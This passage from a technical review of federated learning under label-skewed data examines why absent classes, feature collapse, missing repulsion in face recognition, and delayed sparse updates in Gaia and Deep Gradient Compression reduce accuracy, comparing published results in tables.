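where the target t_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. A step of SGD therefore changes the bias b_c by η(t_c − p_c) and the weights w_c by η(t_c − p_c)h. If a worker has no images of class c, t_c is always 0. Since p_c is always positive, b_c falls at every step. The weights w_c also move away from the features of every image the worker has. In many networks features can't be negative, so this change never raises the class's score on any image, including images that really show the class.

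Averaged over a worker's images, the bias changes by

η × (share of class c − average predicted probability of class c)

Suppose five workers each hold two of ten classes, with equal numbers of examples from each class, and the model gives every class a probability of 0.1. One step at a learning rate of 1 changes the bias by 0.5 − 0.1 = +0.4 for a class the worker holds and by 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 for a class it lacks. The absolute changes across all ten classes add up to 1.6, which is the worker's label distance.

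If all five workers take part, each class gains 0.4 at one worker and loses 0.1 at the other four, so the changes cancel. If only two take part, their four classes gain (0.4 − 0.1)/2 = 0.15 each and the other six lose 0.1 each. The global model is then biased towards the classes of whichever workers took part last, which fits the swings in accuracy that Li and colleagues saw with few workers per round.

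More local steps make each worker's model more one-sided. If only the biases change, ten steps cut the combined probability that a worker's model assigns to its eight absent classes from 80% to 19%. In this symmetric example, the biases still cancel when averaged, no matter how many steps the workers take. Biases alone therefore can't explain why accuracy falls when all workers take part.

Missing classes also affect the rest of the network. A worker with images of cats but not dogs can reduce its loss by lowering the probability of "dog" for every image. On pooled data, that would raise the loss on dog images, so training would have to develop features that distinguish the two animals. Once the worker's model has stopped predicting dogs, its loss provides little gradient for learning those features.

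Rare classes have a milder version of the same problem. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Learning with Label Distribution Skew via Logits Calibration*, consider a worker with n_r images of a rare class r and n_j of a common class j. The score of class r on its own images tends to fall when

n_j/n_r > (1 − p_r) ‖h_r‖² / (q_r h_r·h_j)

Here p_r and q_r are the average probabilities that the model assigns to class r on images of class r and class j, respectively, and h_r and h_j are the average features of those images. If both probabilities are 0.1 and the features are nearly identical, the threshold is 9, so the model gets worse at recognizing a class with less than a tenth of the images.

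The average predicted probability of a class stops falling once it matches the class's share of the worker's data, but for an absent class it can keep falling toward zero. This may help explain why accuracy in Zhao and colleagues' experiments dropped most steeply just before workers lost their last few images of other classes.

Some workers in real collections also have no images of certain classes. *Federated Transfer Learning for Medical Image Classification under Mixed Skew* (2026) uses skin-lesion images from five workers. One worker has only three of the eight classes. Another has 94% of its images in a single class and none in two others.

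### Forgetting within a round

Zhang and colleagues trained a model on skewed CIFAR-10 data with five workers for 400 rounds, then measured its accuracy on each class before and after a local update. All workers started from the same global model. Afterward, accuracy had risen on each worker's common classes, fallen sharply on its rare ones, and dropped to almost zero on those it lacked.

Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Vacant Classes in Label-Skewed Federated Learning*, found a similar but less uniform pattern. Their example worker lacked six CIFAR-10 classes: planes, cars, birds, deer, frogs and horses. Accuracy fell markedly on these classes but came close to zero only on some, such as frogs. It also fell on cats, which were rare in that worker's data.

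The share of each class in a worker's data seems to cause these changes. *Towards Fast and Stable Federated Learning* (2023) reports an experiment that removed images of a worker's dominant class after 50 rounds. Local training then improved accuracy on that class much less, and reduced it when the number of remaining images fell below a certain level.

Averaging restores some of the accuracy a worker loses on classes missing from its data. *FedBABU* (Oh, Kim and Yun, 2021) measured accuracy at each stage of a round, with a tenth of the workers taking part and ten local passes. Accuracy on the classes a worker lacked was high after averaging and fell steeply during local training. Accuracy on the classes it held did the opposite. Both changes were larger when the skew was stronger.

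*Flashback* (2024) calls the two losses local forgetting and aggregation forgetting. *Exploiting Label Skews in Federated Learning with Model Concatenation* (Diao, Li and He, 2024) demonstrates aggregation forgetting with two workers, one with data on planes and birds and the other with data on cars and trucks. Each worker's accuracy on its own classes rose during local training and fell considerably when the server averaged the models. *Learning Critically* (2025) likewise reports that a global model did much worse than a worker's own model on that worker's two main classes.

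Accuracy on a single class can exaggerate how much a model has learned or forgotten. A model that labels every image "dog" has perfect accuracy on dogs, so a drop after averaging may only mean that the averaged model predicts "dog" less often. Similarly, a model that misclassifies every frog may still have features that distinguish frogs but assign too low a score to "frog".

### Does ignoring the absent classes help?

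If the loss function causes the forgetting, changing it should help. One change weights each class in the softmax by its share π_c of the worker's data:

ℓ = −log [ π_y exp(s_y) / Σ π_c exp(s_c) ]

*Re-Weighted Softmax Cross-Entropy to Control Forgetting in Federated Learning* (2023) tested a loss that gives absent classes a weight of zero, so training no longer pushes their scores down directly. On CIFAR-10, local forgetting was high with FedAvg and much lower with the new loss, particularly late in training. This is good evidence that the softmax gradient causes much of the forgetting.

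FedLC, a similar method by Zhang and colleagues, subtracts τ/n_c^(1/4) from each class's score during local training, where n_c is the worker's number of images of class c and τ is a constant. The deduction is τ/2 for a class with 16 images and τ/10 for one with 10,000, so the rarer class needs a higher score to reach the same loss. For an absent class the deduction is infinite, which removes the class from the softmax.

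In their tests on CIFAR-10 with 20 workers, FedLC raised accuracy from 52.2% to 61.9% with two classes per worker, and from 37.6% to 54.6% on a Dirichlet partition with a parameter of 0.05. (All Dirichlet partitions in this section follow the NIID-Bench procedure.)

Later studies did not reproduce gains of this size. Diao and colleagues ran FedLC and FedAvg with 40 workers and ten local passes per round. FedLC was 3.8 points less accurate than FedAvg with two classes per worker and only 0.5 points more accurate with three.

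The number of local passes probably explains some of the disagreement. In Zhang and colleagues' test on a mild Dirichlet partition, FedLC's advantage was 16.2 points with one local pass per round, 3.2 with five and 1.4 with twenty. FedAvg was badly undertrained with one pass, so much of the 16.2-point advantage may come from FedLC training faster.

Ignoring absent classes also removes useful information. If a worker has only one class, the weighted softmax always gives that class a probability of 1, so the loss is zero for every image and the worker learns nothing. With two classes, it learns to tell them apart but gets no direct training in telling either from the other eight. Lowering the scores of absent classes is therefore a useful part of a worker's contribution, but it becomes harmful when it goes too far.

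### Is the damage in the output layer or the features?

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *No Fear of Heterogeneity*, compared workers' models layer by layer. They trained a seven-layer network with FedAvg on CIFAR-10, with ten workers and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1. They then gave all the workers' models the same images and compared each layer's outputs using centered kernel alignment (CKA):

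CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y hold the two models' outputs, with one row per image and each column shifted to average zero. ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A value of 1 means the outputs are identical except for rotation and scale, and 0 means they are unrelated. Similarity was lower than with IID data in every layer, and lowest in the output layer.

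Differences between workers can cancel out in the average, so Luo and colleagues also tested the output layer directly. After federated training, they retrained only that layer on the pooled training images. This retraining isn't possible in real federated learning because workers would have to share data or features, but it gives a good estimate of the accuracy that the existing features allow.

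| Dirichlet parameter | FedAvg (%) | Output layer retrained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68.6 | 72.5 |
| 0.1 | 58.6 | 64.7 |
| 0.05 | 52.3 | 57.5 |

Retraining adds 3.9 to 6.2 points, and even 100 images per class are enough for most of the gain. Going from a parameter of 0.5 to 0.05 lowers accuracy by 16.3 points before retraining and by 15.0 points after it, so most of the additional loss is in the features. Luo and colleagues conclude that the output layer is the primary reason for the accuracy loss, but their results don't support this for strong skew. They acknowledge that retraining does not restore accuracy to the IID level under strong skew, and attribute this to the quality of the features.

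The gain from retraining also depends on the dataset. At a parameter of 0.5, retraining added 13.3 points on CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 with images from ImageNet, but only 0.6 on CIFAR-100. For practical use, Luo and colleagues propose that workers send the mean and covariance of their features for each class. The server draws artificial features from the corresponding normal distributions and retrains the output layer on them. This added 2.4 to 4.1 points on CIFAR-10.

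Shi, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Dimensional Collapse in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, trained models on CIFAR-100 at four levels of skew and computed the covariance matrix of the features on test images. Its singular values measure how much the features vary in different directions. As skew increased, more of these values approached zero, both in workers' models and in the global model. The features therefore varied along fewer dimensions, which makes many classes harder to separate.

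Their explanation uses the same difference between target and prediction as the output-layer gradient. In a network without nonlinear functions, the growth of the feature layers depends on the matrix

G = Σ μ_c (e_c − p̄_c) x̄_cᵀ

where μ_c is the worker's share of class c, e_c is the target vector, p̄_c is the average prediction for that class and x̄_c is its average image. An absent class contributes nothing to the sum. With two classes, G has a rank of at most two, compared with nine for all ten, so only a few directions in the features grow much.

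To test whether collapse reduces accuracy, Shi and colleagues added a penalty on correlations between features. With ten workers on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the penalty raised FedAvg's accuracy from 35.0% to 40.3% under strong skew (parameter 0.05) and from 46.9% to 50.0% under mild skew (0.5). The accuracy gap between the two skew levels narrowed only from 11.9 to 9.7 points. With 100 workers, the penalty added 9.0 points under strong skew and 8.4 under mild skew. It also added about two points on IID data with ten workers. Much of its benefit is therefore not specific to strong label skew.

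*FedCC* (2026) also reports that when each worker held one CIFAR-10 class, the features in workers' models collapsed along class-specific directions, and averaging the models produced a weak global model. This evidence comes from two-dimensional plots of the features, so it does not measure how much the collapse reduces accuracy.

Averaging can also damage features when no classes are missing. In *The Other Side of the Coin*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave each worker images in a different style, such as sketches or photographs. After averaging, features of the same class were more scattered and those of different classes were less distinct. The relative increase in scatter was larger in deeper layers, and the features no longer fitted the output layer well. Because the experiment used feature skew, its results don't establish how large the effect is under label skew.

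### Joining features instead of averaging them

Diao and colleagues' method, FedConcat, avoids averaging feature layers that workers have trained on very different classes. It has three stages:

1. The server groups workers with similar class shares, using k-means clustering.
2. Each group trains its own network with FedAvg.
3. The server places the groups' feature layers side by side and freezes them. All workers then use FedAvg to train one new output layer on the combined features.

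If one group has mostly cat images and another mostly dog images, the new output layer receives both groups' features for every image. To avoid revealing its class shares, a worker can instead send the server a model after one round of local training. The server feeds the model random noise and uses its average prediction to estimate the shares. This works because local training biases the model toward the worker's classes.

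With 40 workers in five groups and the same amount of communication as FedAvg, FedConcat raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 53.6% to 56.9% when each worker had two classes, and from 59.9% to 64.2% on a mild Dirichlet partition. If averaging incompatible features were the main cause of the loss, the gain should have been larger under the stronger skew, but it was smaller.

On CIFAR-100, with 200 workers and a much larger network, the gains increased with skew. Accuracy rose from 62.0% to 66.3% on the mildly skewed Dirichlet partition and from 21.6% to 34.4% with three classes per worker.

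The combined network is also larger than the one FedAvg trains. Diao and colleagues therefore used the other methods to train a network of the same size, and FedConcat was still more accurate with two classes per worker. They also offer a proof that joined features contain more information about the labels than averaged ones. However, the proof assumes most of what it needs to show, because it takes for granted that averaged features contain less information about a worker's data than that worker's own features do.

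FedConcat only partly removes the effects of absent classes. Each group still learns its features from a skewed mix of classes, and workers still lack some classes when they train the final output layer.

### How much of the loss does each account explain?

Guo and colleagues ran several of these methods with the same network and ten workers. Two are designed to preserve what the global model has learned about other classes. FedNTD, from *Preservation of the Global Knowledge by Not-True Distillation in Federated Learning* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2021), penalizes a worker's model for changing the global model's relative predictions among the incorrect classes. Guo and colleagues' own method, FedVLS, does this only for absent classes. It also leaves absent classes out of the main loss and penalizes the worker's model for giving common classes high scores on images of other classes.

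The table gives accuracy at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.05 and, in points, how far this is below the same method's accuracy at 0.5.

| Method | CIFAR-10 (%) | Drop | Tiny ImageNet (%) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 62.9 | 28.6 | 35.2 | 11.8 |
| FedLC | 57.3 | 34.7 | 35.6 | 12.5 |
| FedConcat | 64.3 | 28.2 | 43.4 | 5.0 |
| FedNTD | 68.7 | 23.8 | 40.7 | 7.4 |
| FedVLS | 75.7 | 17.0 | 45.2 | 3.3 |

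FedVLS removes about 40% of FedAvg's accuracy drop on CIFAR-10 and about 70% on Tiny ImageNet, so forgetting absent and rare classes probably causes a substantial part of the extra accuracy loss under strong skew. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, which used a different network, retraining the output layer removed only 8% of the corresponding drop. FedVLS probably removes more because it acts during training and so also protects the features, whereas retraining the output layer comes too late to repair them.

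FedConcat removes more than half of the drop on Tiny ImageNet but almost none on CIFAR-10. On a CIFAR-10 partition with two shards per worker, however, it reached 62.0% accuracy, compared with 44.6% for FedAvg. FedNTD and FedVLS reached 67.4% and 68.0%, even though both average the whole network. Averaging features therefore does less harm when local training preserves the model's ability to recognize the other classes.

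These percentages can't be added together, because a method that reduces forgetting also reduces drift and feature collapse. The estimate for FedVLS may also be too high, because it comes from the paper that introduced the method. FedLC's large gains shrank or disappeared when other groups tested it.

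## Why does face recognition fail although it never uses the training labels at test time?

A face-recognition system usually discards its classification layer after training and keeps only the features, so bias in that layer can't directly affect the result. Recognition can still fail completely when each person's photographs are all at one worker, because training on skewed data also damages the features. Hsieh and colleagues trained face models on such a partition, one with FedAvg and one with Gaia, and both performed no better than chance. Later studies trained good face models on similar partitions, so the failure is avoidable, but its exact cause is still uncertain.

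### From classifying people to comparing photographs

Face verification means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. The network converts each photograph into a feature vector, and the system accepts the pair as a match if the distance between the vectors is below a threshold. The people in the test do not appear in the training data, so the network has no classes for them.

During training, however, the network is an ordinary classifier with one class per person. Its output layer has a class vector w_c for each person c. Cross-entropy training separates the features of different people by moving each photograph's features h toward the correct person's class vector and away from the other class vectors.

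Hsieh and colleagues used the center-loss model, which Wen, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2016. It adds a second term to the cross-entropy loss for a photograph of person y:

ℓ = −log p_y + (λ/2) ‖h − m_y‖²

Here m_y is a running average of that person's features, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The second term pulls the features of each person's photographs together, but it would also be zero if every photograph of every person had identical features. Only the cross-entropy term keeps different people's features apart.

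### Two workers with thousands of people each

Hsieh and colleagues trained a face recognition network on CASIA-WebFace, which has 494,414 photographs of 10,575 people. They divided the photographs between two workers, either at random or by identity. They tested the network on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), which has 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people. Half of the pairs in the standard LFW test show the same person, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

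Gaia with a 20% threshold and FedAvg with 50 local steps both worked well on the IID partition but scored 50% on the exclusive one.

The paper's parameter table lists four nodes for this experiment, although the researchers divided the data between two workers. It also lists eight nodes for ImageNet, which they divided between two workers as well, so a node is probably one machine and several machines shared a partition. The difference hardly matters for interpreting the result, because even four separate workers would have had more than 2,600 people each.

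A complete failure is surprising because the label distance is only 1.0 when two workers share no classes. At the same distance, GoogLeNet lost 16.3 points with FedAvg on ImageNet but still learned a useful model. A score of exactly 50% is also unusually low even for a network with poor features, because crude features tend to separate some pairs. Either the network gave nearly the same output for every face or training diverged numerically.

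Hsieh and colleagues report only one setting per algorithm for face recognition. On CIFAR-10, several complete failures disappeared when they changed the setting slightly, so the size of the accuracy loss on faces may depend partly on the settings they chose. The learning rate started at 0.025, ten times the rate for GoogLeNet on ImageNet, which lets the workers' models drift further apart. But two different algorithms failed on the skewed data and neither failed on IID data, so skew clearly contributed.

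Too little communication probably also contributed. Hsieh and colleagues state that all their models reach high accuracy on skewed partitions under full synchronization, once group normalization replaces batch normalization.

Because verification uses no output layer, the failure also supports the earlier evidence from CIFAR-10 that skew damages the features.

### No worker sees both faces

The usual explanation is that no worker can learn to tell apart people whose photographs are at different workers. If Anna and Beth look alike but Anna's photographs are at one worker and Beth's are at another, no worker compares their faces during training.

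If the workers share the whole output layer, a worker may have Beth's class vector without having her photographs. At the start of a round, this vector is a reasonable substitute for the photographs, and training can push Anna's features away from it. But the softmax gradient also pushes the vector away from the features of every face the worker has, while the feature layers also change. After many local steps, the vector may no longer resemble Beth's features.

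The problem is most severe when each worker has only one person and no access to the other class vectors. Yu, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Federated Learning with Only Positive Labels*, analyze this case with a contrastive loss:

ℓ = α d(h, w_y)² + β Σ_{c≠y} max(0, ν − d(h, w_c))²

The first part of the loss pulls a photograph's features toward the correct class vector. The second pushes them away from any other class vector closer than a margin ν. A phone with only its owner's photographs and class vector can compute only the first part, which reaches its minimum of zero when the features of all photographs and all class vectors are identical. Every worker can reach this solution, and averaging the workers' models preserves it.

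More frequent synchronization would not prevent this collapse, because the average gradient is wrong from the first step. It lacks the part that pushes different people's embeddings apart, which no worker computes. More frequent synchronization can help with client drift, where the average gradient is correct at the start of a round and the error comes from workers taking too many steps alone.

The workers in Hsieh and colleagues' experiments were far from this limit. Each learned to tell thousands of people apart, and the version of FedAvg used there averages all the weights, including those of the output layer. So collapse from a loss that only attracts can't by itself explain the result.

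### Adding the repulsion at the server

Yu and colleagues' remedy, Federated Averaging with Spreadout (FedAwS), leaves attraction to the workers and adds repulsion at the server. Each worker returns its feature layers and its own class vector. The server averages the feature layers, collects the class vectors, and takes a gradient step on

Σ_c Σ_{c'≠c} max(0, ν − d(w_c, w_c'))²

which separates class vectors that are too close. The server never needs a photograph, because each class vector stands in for that person's features. Yu and colleagues prove that the combined loss approaches the full contrastive loss as features get closer to their class vectors.

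They also bound the classification error. Let ε be the average distance between a photograph's features and the correct class vector, and ρ the smallest distance between any two class vectors. A photograph can be closer to a wrong class vector only if it is at least ρ/2 from the correct one. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction 2ε/ρ of photographs are that far away. With ε = 0.1 and ρ = 1, the error is at most 20%. Attraction alone reduces ε but lets ρ shrink too, so it doesn't guarantee a low error. The bound covers only the people in the training set, so it doesn't guarantee good verification of new faces.

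Yu and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with one class per worker. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Fixed vectors" means the class vectors kept their random starting values.

| Training | CIFAR-10, ResNet-8 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction only | 10.7 | 9.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Fixed vectors | 83.3 | 92.1 | 65.1 | 67.5 |
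| FedAwS | 86.3 | 92.4 | 67.9 | 69.6 |
| Ordinary training with all classes | 88.4 | 92.4 | 68.0 | 70.0 |

Attraction alone leaves every network at about chance accuracy, as expected from the analysis. Fixing the class vectors recovers most of the accuracy because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to each other, so they are already well separated.

These results are far better than the 44% that Zhao and colleagues reached with FedAvg and one CIFAR-10 class per worker, but they don't show that FedAwS prevents client drift. In the algorithm as Yu and colleagues describe it, a worker takes only one gradient step per round, so drift can't build up within a round.

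Fixed vectors work less well with many classes. On Amazon670K, a product dataset with 670,091 labels, they gave 4.3% accuracy, compared with 33.1% for FedAwS and 35.2% for ordinary training. On another large dataset, WikiLSHTC, FedAwS was 16.9 points below ordinary training. A later method, from *Federated Learning with Only Positive Labels by Exploring Label Correlations* (2024), accounts for relations between labels instead of treating all labels equally. It is designed for examples with several correct labels, but a training photograph in face recognition normally has only one.

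### A thousand phones with one face each

In *FedFace*, Aggarwal, Zhou and Jain (2021) applied the same idea to faces. They first trained a 64-layer network on 9,000 people from CASIA-WebFace in the ordinary way. They then gave the photographs of 1,000 other people to 1,000 workers, one person each, and continued training for 200 rounds. Each worker's class vector started as the average of that person's features, and the server pushed the class vectors apart after every round.

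The table shows accuracy on LFW. For the harder benchmarks IJB-A and IJB-C, it shows the percentage of same-person pairs that the system accepts when it wrongly accepts 0.1% of different-person pairs.

| Training after the first 9,000 people | LFW | IJB-A | IJB-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.15 | 81.43 | 84.78 |
| FedAvg, attraction only | 68.88 | 19.75 | 14.04 |
| FedFace without repulsion | 75.90 | 34.16 | 25.40 |
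| Fixed random class vectors | 94.61 | 70.13 | 69.30 |
| FedFace | 99.28 | 83.79 | 88.21 |
| Central training on the 1,000 people | 99.32 | 84.18 | 88.76 |

Without repulsion, the additional training ruined a good network. This is strong evidence for the collapse, since the run in the third row differs from FedFace only in lacking the repulsion step. Accuracy stayed above chance, probably because the network started with good features and the learning rate was only 0.001.

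With repulsion, FedFace achieved about 86% of central training's improvement on both IJB benchmarks. But that improvement was small, and most of the final accuracy came from the initial central training. The experiment shows that one-person workers can refine a face model, but not that they could train one from scratch.

Aggarwal and colleagues also used plain FedAvg to train on 10,000 people divided equally among different numbers of workers, from 4 to 10,000. They report that the features gathered around a single point when each worker had one person. This again suggests that such a collapse is unlikely to explain a failure with two workers.

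### Workers with several hundred people

Niu and Deng (2022), in *Federated Learning for Face Recognition with Gradient Correction*, studied a case between these extremes. They divided CASIA-WebFace among 36 workers, with about 290 people each. Every worker trained a private output layer for its own people, and the server averaged only the feature layers. Niu and Deng call this baseline FedPE. It separates people at the same worker but does nothing to push apart people at different workers.

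Their method, FedGC, adds this repulsion at the server. For each class vector w, the server computes the loss

−log [ exp(w·w) / (exp(w·w) + Σ exp(v·w)) ]

where the sum covers the class vectors v at all other workers. It holds w fixed and moves only the vectors v, pushing hardest on those most similar to w. This imitates the part of the ordinary softmax gradient that is missing when workers train separately.

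The next table gives verification accuracy in percent, both on LFW and averaged over seven benchmarks that include LFW. CosFace and ArcFace are versions of the softmax loss that require a wider margin between people.

| Loss | Central training | FedPE | FedPE, fixed vectors | FedGC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 99.8 / 88.3 | 94.8 / 79.2 | 96.1 / 81.6 | 98.4 / 86.6 |
| CosFace | 99.1 / 90.9 | 98.2 / 86.3 | 96.4 / 79.2 | 98.8 / 88.8 |
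| ArcFace | 97.6 / 85.1 | 98.2 / 86.1 | 95.9 / 75.4 | 98.7 / 88.0 |

On average, FedGC closes about 80% of the gap between FedPE and central training when the loss is softmax, and just over half when it is CosFace. Missing repulsion therefore accounts for a substantial part of the gap. Niu and Deng also examined four pairs of people whose class vectors were very similar under FedPE, where the two people in each pair came from different workers. Each pair's features merged into one cluster with FedPE but formed separate clusters with FedGC.

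LFW is too easy to show how much accuracy FedPE loses. With CosFace, FedPE is only 0.9 points below central training on LFW. On MegaFace, a benchmark with a million distractor photographs, FedPE accepts 62.6% of same-person pairs at a false-accept rate of one in a million, compared with 72.8% for FedGC and 83.3% for central training.

Niu and Deng's conclusion that FedGC matches central training is less certain. They kept the learning rate at 0.1 throughout, including in the central runs. With ArcFace, even FedPE beat central training, which suggests that this learning rate did not suit the central runs. They also did no federated run on an IID partition, so the gaps may include losses unrelated to skew.

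### Did sharing the output layer cause the collapse?

The lack of repulsion between people at different workers should have mattered less in Hsieh and colleagues' experiment than in Niu and Deng's. With Hsieh and colleagues' two equal workers, about half of all pairs of people share a worker, so training can separate them directly. With Niu and Deng's 36 workers, only about 3% do. Yet Niu and Deng's method, FedPE, reached 94.8% on LFW, while Hsieh and colleagues' runs ended at 50%.

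One difference is that FedPE keeps the output layers private. Niu and Deng report that training deeper networks on faces can easily collapse when methods share the whole network, and that private output layers help it converge. They give no accuracies for the shared version, but their observation fits Hsieh and colleagues' result.

A shared output layer could cause collapse because it lets each worker reduce its loss without learning to tell faces apart. At first, the model assigns about half of the predicted probability to people at the other worker. A worker can lower that probability by giving all its own faces a common feature and moving the absent people's class vectors away from it, but this makes the features of those faces more alike. A private output layer has no class vectors for absent people, so a worker can't reduce its loss this way.

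Hsieh and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the two experiments also use different networks, losses and learning rates. Niu and Deng's algorithm, as written, takes one gradient step per round instead of 50. Repeating the two-worker experiment with private output layers and different numbers of local steps would help separate the possible causes.

### Correcting drift without repulsion

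*Federated Face Recognition* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2021) came close to the accuracy of central training without any repulsion between workers. Its method is also called FedFace but is unrelated to Aggarwal and colleagues' system. Three workers each had a different public dataset, with about 85,000, 94,000 and 9,000 people, and kept their output layers private.

Plain FedAvg was clearly less accurate than central training, and the gap widened as the number of local steps rose from 100 to 400 and 1,600. This points to client drift. To reduce it, the server measures how far the shared feature layers moved in the last round, divides by the learning rate to get M, and sends M to the workers. With T local steps per round, each step is

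θ ← θ − η(g + βM/T)

where θ is the worker's copy of the feature layers, g is its own gradient and β is 0.9. Every worker therefore moves partly in a direction that all of them helped to set. The server also tries out random weightings for the average on private validation data and gradually shifts toward those that work best.

The two changes together gave results near or above central training on most benchmarks, including in a test with 12 workers. Workers that each hold photographs of tens of thousands of people may therefore need little repulsion between workers, since each already has many similar faces to separate. But the three datasets also differ in their kinds of photographs and people, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of label skew.

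Federated training can also produce useful facial features when the classes are not individual people. *Accurate and Private Diagnosis of Rare Genetic Syndromes from Facial Images* (2025) reports a system that identifies genetic syndromes by comparing patients' faces. The system kept at least 90% of the central model's performance in every setting tested, including highly imbalanced partitions.

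## Why do methods that send only large updates also fail?

Gaia and Deep Gradient Compression reduce communication by holding back small updates. On IID data, much of what they hold back is noise that cancels out over time. On skewed data, a worker's small updates consistently favour its own classes, so they add up. In Gaia, these updates turn the workers' copies of the model into different classifiers. In Deep Gradient Compression, they reach the shared model late and may move it in the wrong direction. The evidence for this explanation is weaker for Deep Gradient Compression, which doesn't reduce accuracy in some networks.

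### Gaia step by step

Each worker k has its own weights w^k and, for every weight, a running total v^k of the changes it has not yet sent. A training step goes like this:

1. The worker computes a gradient on a minibatch of its own images and uses it, with momentum, to calculate a change to each weight.
2. It applies the changes to its own copy at once and adds them to v^k.
3. For each weight j, it checks whether |v_j^k / w_j^k| is above the threshold. If so, it sends v_j^k to all the other workers and resets it to zero.
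4. It adds the changes it receives from the others to its own copy.

Gaia sends only updates that change a weight by more than a threshold, which falls whenever the learning rate does. Hsieh reports that in three kinds of machine-learning task, more than 95% of updates changed a weight by less than 1%, so Gaia can avoid most communication.

All workers apply the same sent changes, so their copies of the model differ only in their unsent changes, which the threshold keeps small for each weight. Hsieh proves that Gaia converges when the loss is convex, but the loss of a deep network is not convex.

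### Nearly equal weights, different classifiers

Hsieh and colleagues tested the two model copies that Gaia produced on ImageNet. When each worker trained on a different 500 of the 1,000 classes, each copy did well on its own worker's classes and very poorly on the other worker's. When the workers trained on IID data, the copies were about equally accurate on both sets of classes.

The weights of the two specialized copies differed by only 0.5% on average, but their activations (the outputs of individual neurons) differed by an average of 173% when both copies processed the same image.

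Such a large difference is possible because a neuron adds up positive and negative terms that nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron has 100 inputs, all equal to 1. Fifty of its weights are 1.00 and fifty are −0.99, so the total is 50 − 49.5 = 0.5. If every weight changes by 0.5% in the direction that raises the total, the sum becomes 50.25 − 49.25 = 1.00, twice as large. In general, if no weight changes by more than a fraction δ,

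relative change in the total ≤ δ × Σ|w_i x_i| / |Σ w_i x_i|

where x_i is the input that weight w_i multiplies. The ratio on the right is 199 in the example, so a 0.5% change in the weights can change the total by almost 100%.

Training changes the weights together, because each worker's gradients move all of them toward recognizing its own classes. If the weights changed in random directions instead, most of the effect would cancel, and the total would typically move by only about 10%. Gaia compares each weight's change with its threshold separately, so it can't detect the combined effect.

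Hsieh and colleagues do not report these percentages for the copies trained on IID data. Activations near zero can produce large percentage differences between those copies too, so the 173% is hard to interpret by itself. The accuracies on each worker's classes are better evidence of specialization because they include a comparison with IID training.

### Deep Gradient Compression and late updates

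In Deep Gradient Compression, workers never apply their unsent changes, so they all have the same model. In each step, a worker does the following:

1. It computes a gradient on its own minibatch and scales it down if it is too large.
2. It adds the gradient to a momentum term, then adds that term to its running total of unsent changes.
3. It sends the largest entries in the total, which are the top 0.1% at the final setting. For these entries, it resets both the total and the momentum to zero.

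All workers then apply the sum of the sent changes to the shared model.

Lin and colleagues justify holding gradients back by showing that accumulating them over T steps is like using a minibatch T times as large. Their equation adds up the gradients of all workers over the same T steps, but each worker actually selects its own largest entries, so a change to a weight may come from one worker's images alone. A large sample of those images represents the whole dataset well when the data is IID, but under an exclusive partition even a large sample contains only that worker's classes.

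*Robust and Communication-Efficient Federated Learning from Non-IID Data* (Sattler, Wiedemann et al., 2019) measured this effect with a linear classifier on MNIST at the start of training. For each weight, they checked how often the gradient from a minibatch had the same sign as the gradient from all the data. With a minibatch of one image, the signs agreed 51% of the time, hardly better than chance. Agreement rose quickly as randomly drawn minibatches grew, but stayed low at any size for minibatches containing images of only one digit.

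Delaying such one-sided updates can destabilize training. In the earlier example with one weight, the losses are 0.5w² and 4.5(w − 1)². At the joint optimum, w = 0.9, the two workers' gradients are 0.9 and −0.9, so they cancel if both workers send them immediately. If both workers instead hold them back for ten steps, with a learning rate of 0.1 and no momentum, worker 1's accumulated change is −0.45 and worker 2's is +0.45 after averaging over the two workers.

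If only worker 1 sends its change, the weight drops to 0.45. Worker 2's gradient is much larger at that weight, so its accumulated change grows to 0.70 one step later. When worker 2 sends that change, the weight jumps to 1.15, overshooting the optimum. With IID data, both workers' expected gradients at the optimum would be zero, so only noise would accumulate.

Lin and colleagues knew that delayed updates could harm training even without skew. They reset the momentum of sent entries so that old momentum wouldn't carry the weights in the wrong direction. They also introduced the warm-up because early gradients can outweigh newer ones. But their limit on gradient size assumes that all workers' gradients have the same distribution, which is false under label skew.

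Hsieh and colleagues measured the unsent changes to the weights while training ResNet20 on CIFAR-10. Over the first 20 epochs, these changes averaged 283% of the weights' values on the exclusive partition and 27% on IID data. Training on the exclusive partition then diverged, although the warm-up had not yet reached its final level. The researchers conclude that the large delayed changes caused the divergence.

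The measurement shows that skew greatly increases the size of the unsent changes. But with this algorithm, ResNet20 also failed on IID data, where the unsent changes were only a tenth as large, so large unsent changes are not necessary for failure. GoogLeNet would have been a better test because, at the same setting, it trained well on IID data and failed on the exclusive partition.

### Does sending more updates help?

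If unsent updates cause Gaia's accuracy loss, a lower threshold should reduce that loss. Hsieh and colleagues tested seven starting thresholds on CIFAR-10. The table gives percent accuracy on the exclusive partition.

| Threshold | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | LeNet | ResNet20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full synchronization | 75.0 | 78.9 | 76.6 | 44.3 |
| 2% | 70.5 | 56.5 | 52.6 | 48.0 |
| 5% | 71.4 | 75.6 | 10.0 | 43.1 |
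| 10% | 10.0 | 68.0 | 10.0 | 45.1 |
| 20% | 37.6 | 67.0 | 10.0 | 38.9 |
| 30% | 26.0 | 23.9 | 10.0 | 39.4 |
| 40% | 20.1 | 33.4 | 10.1 | 28.5 |
| 50% | 22.2 | 26.7 | 10.0 | 28.4 |

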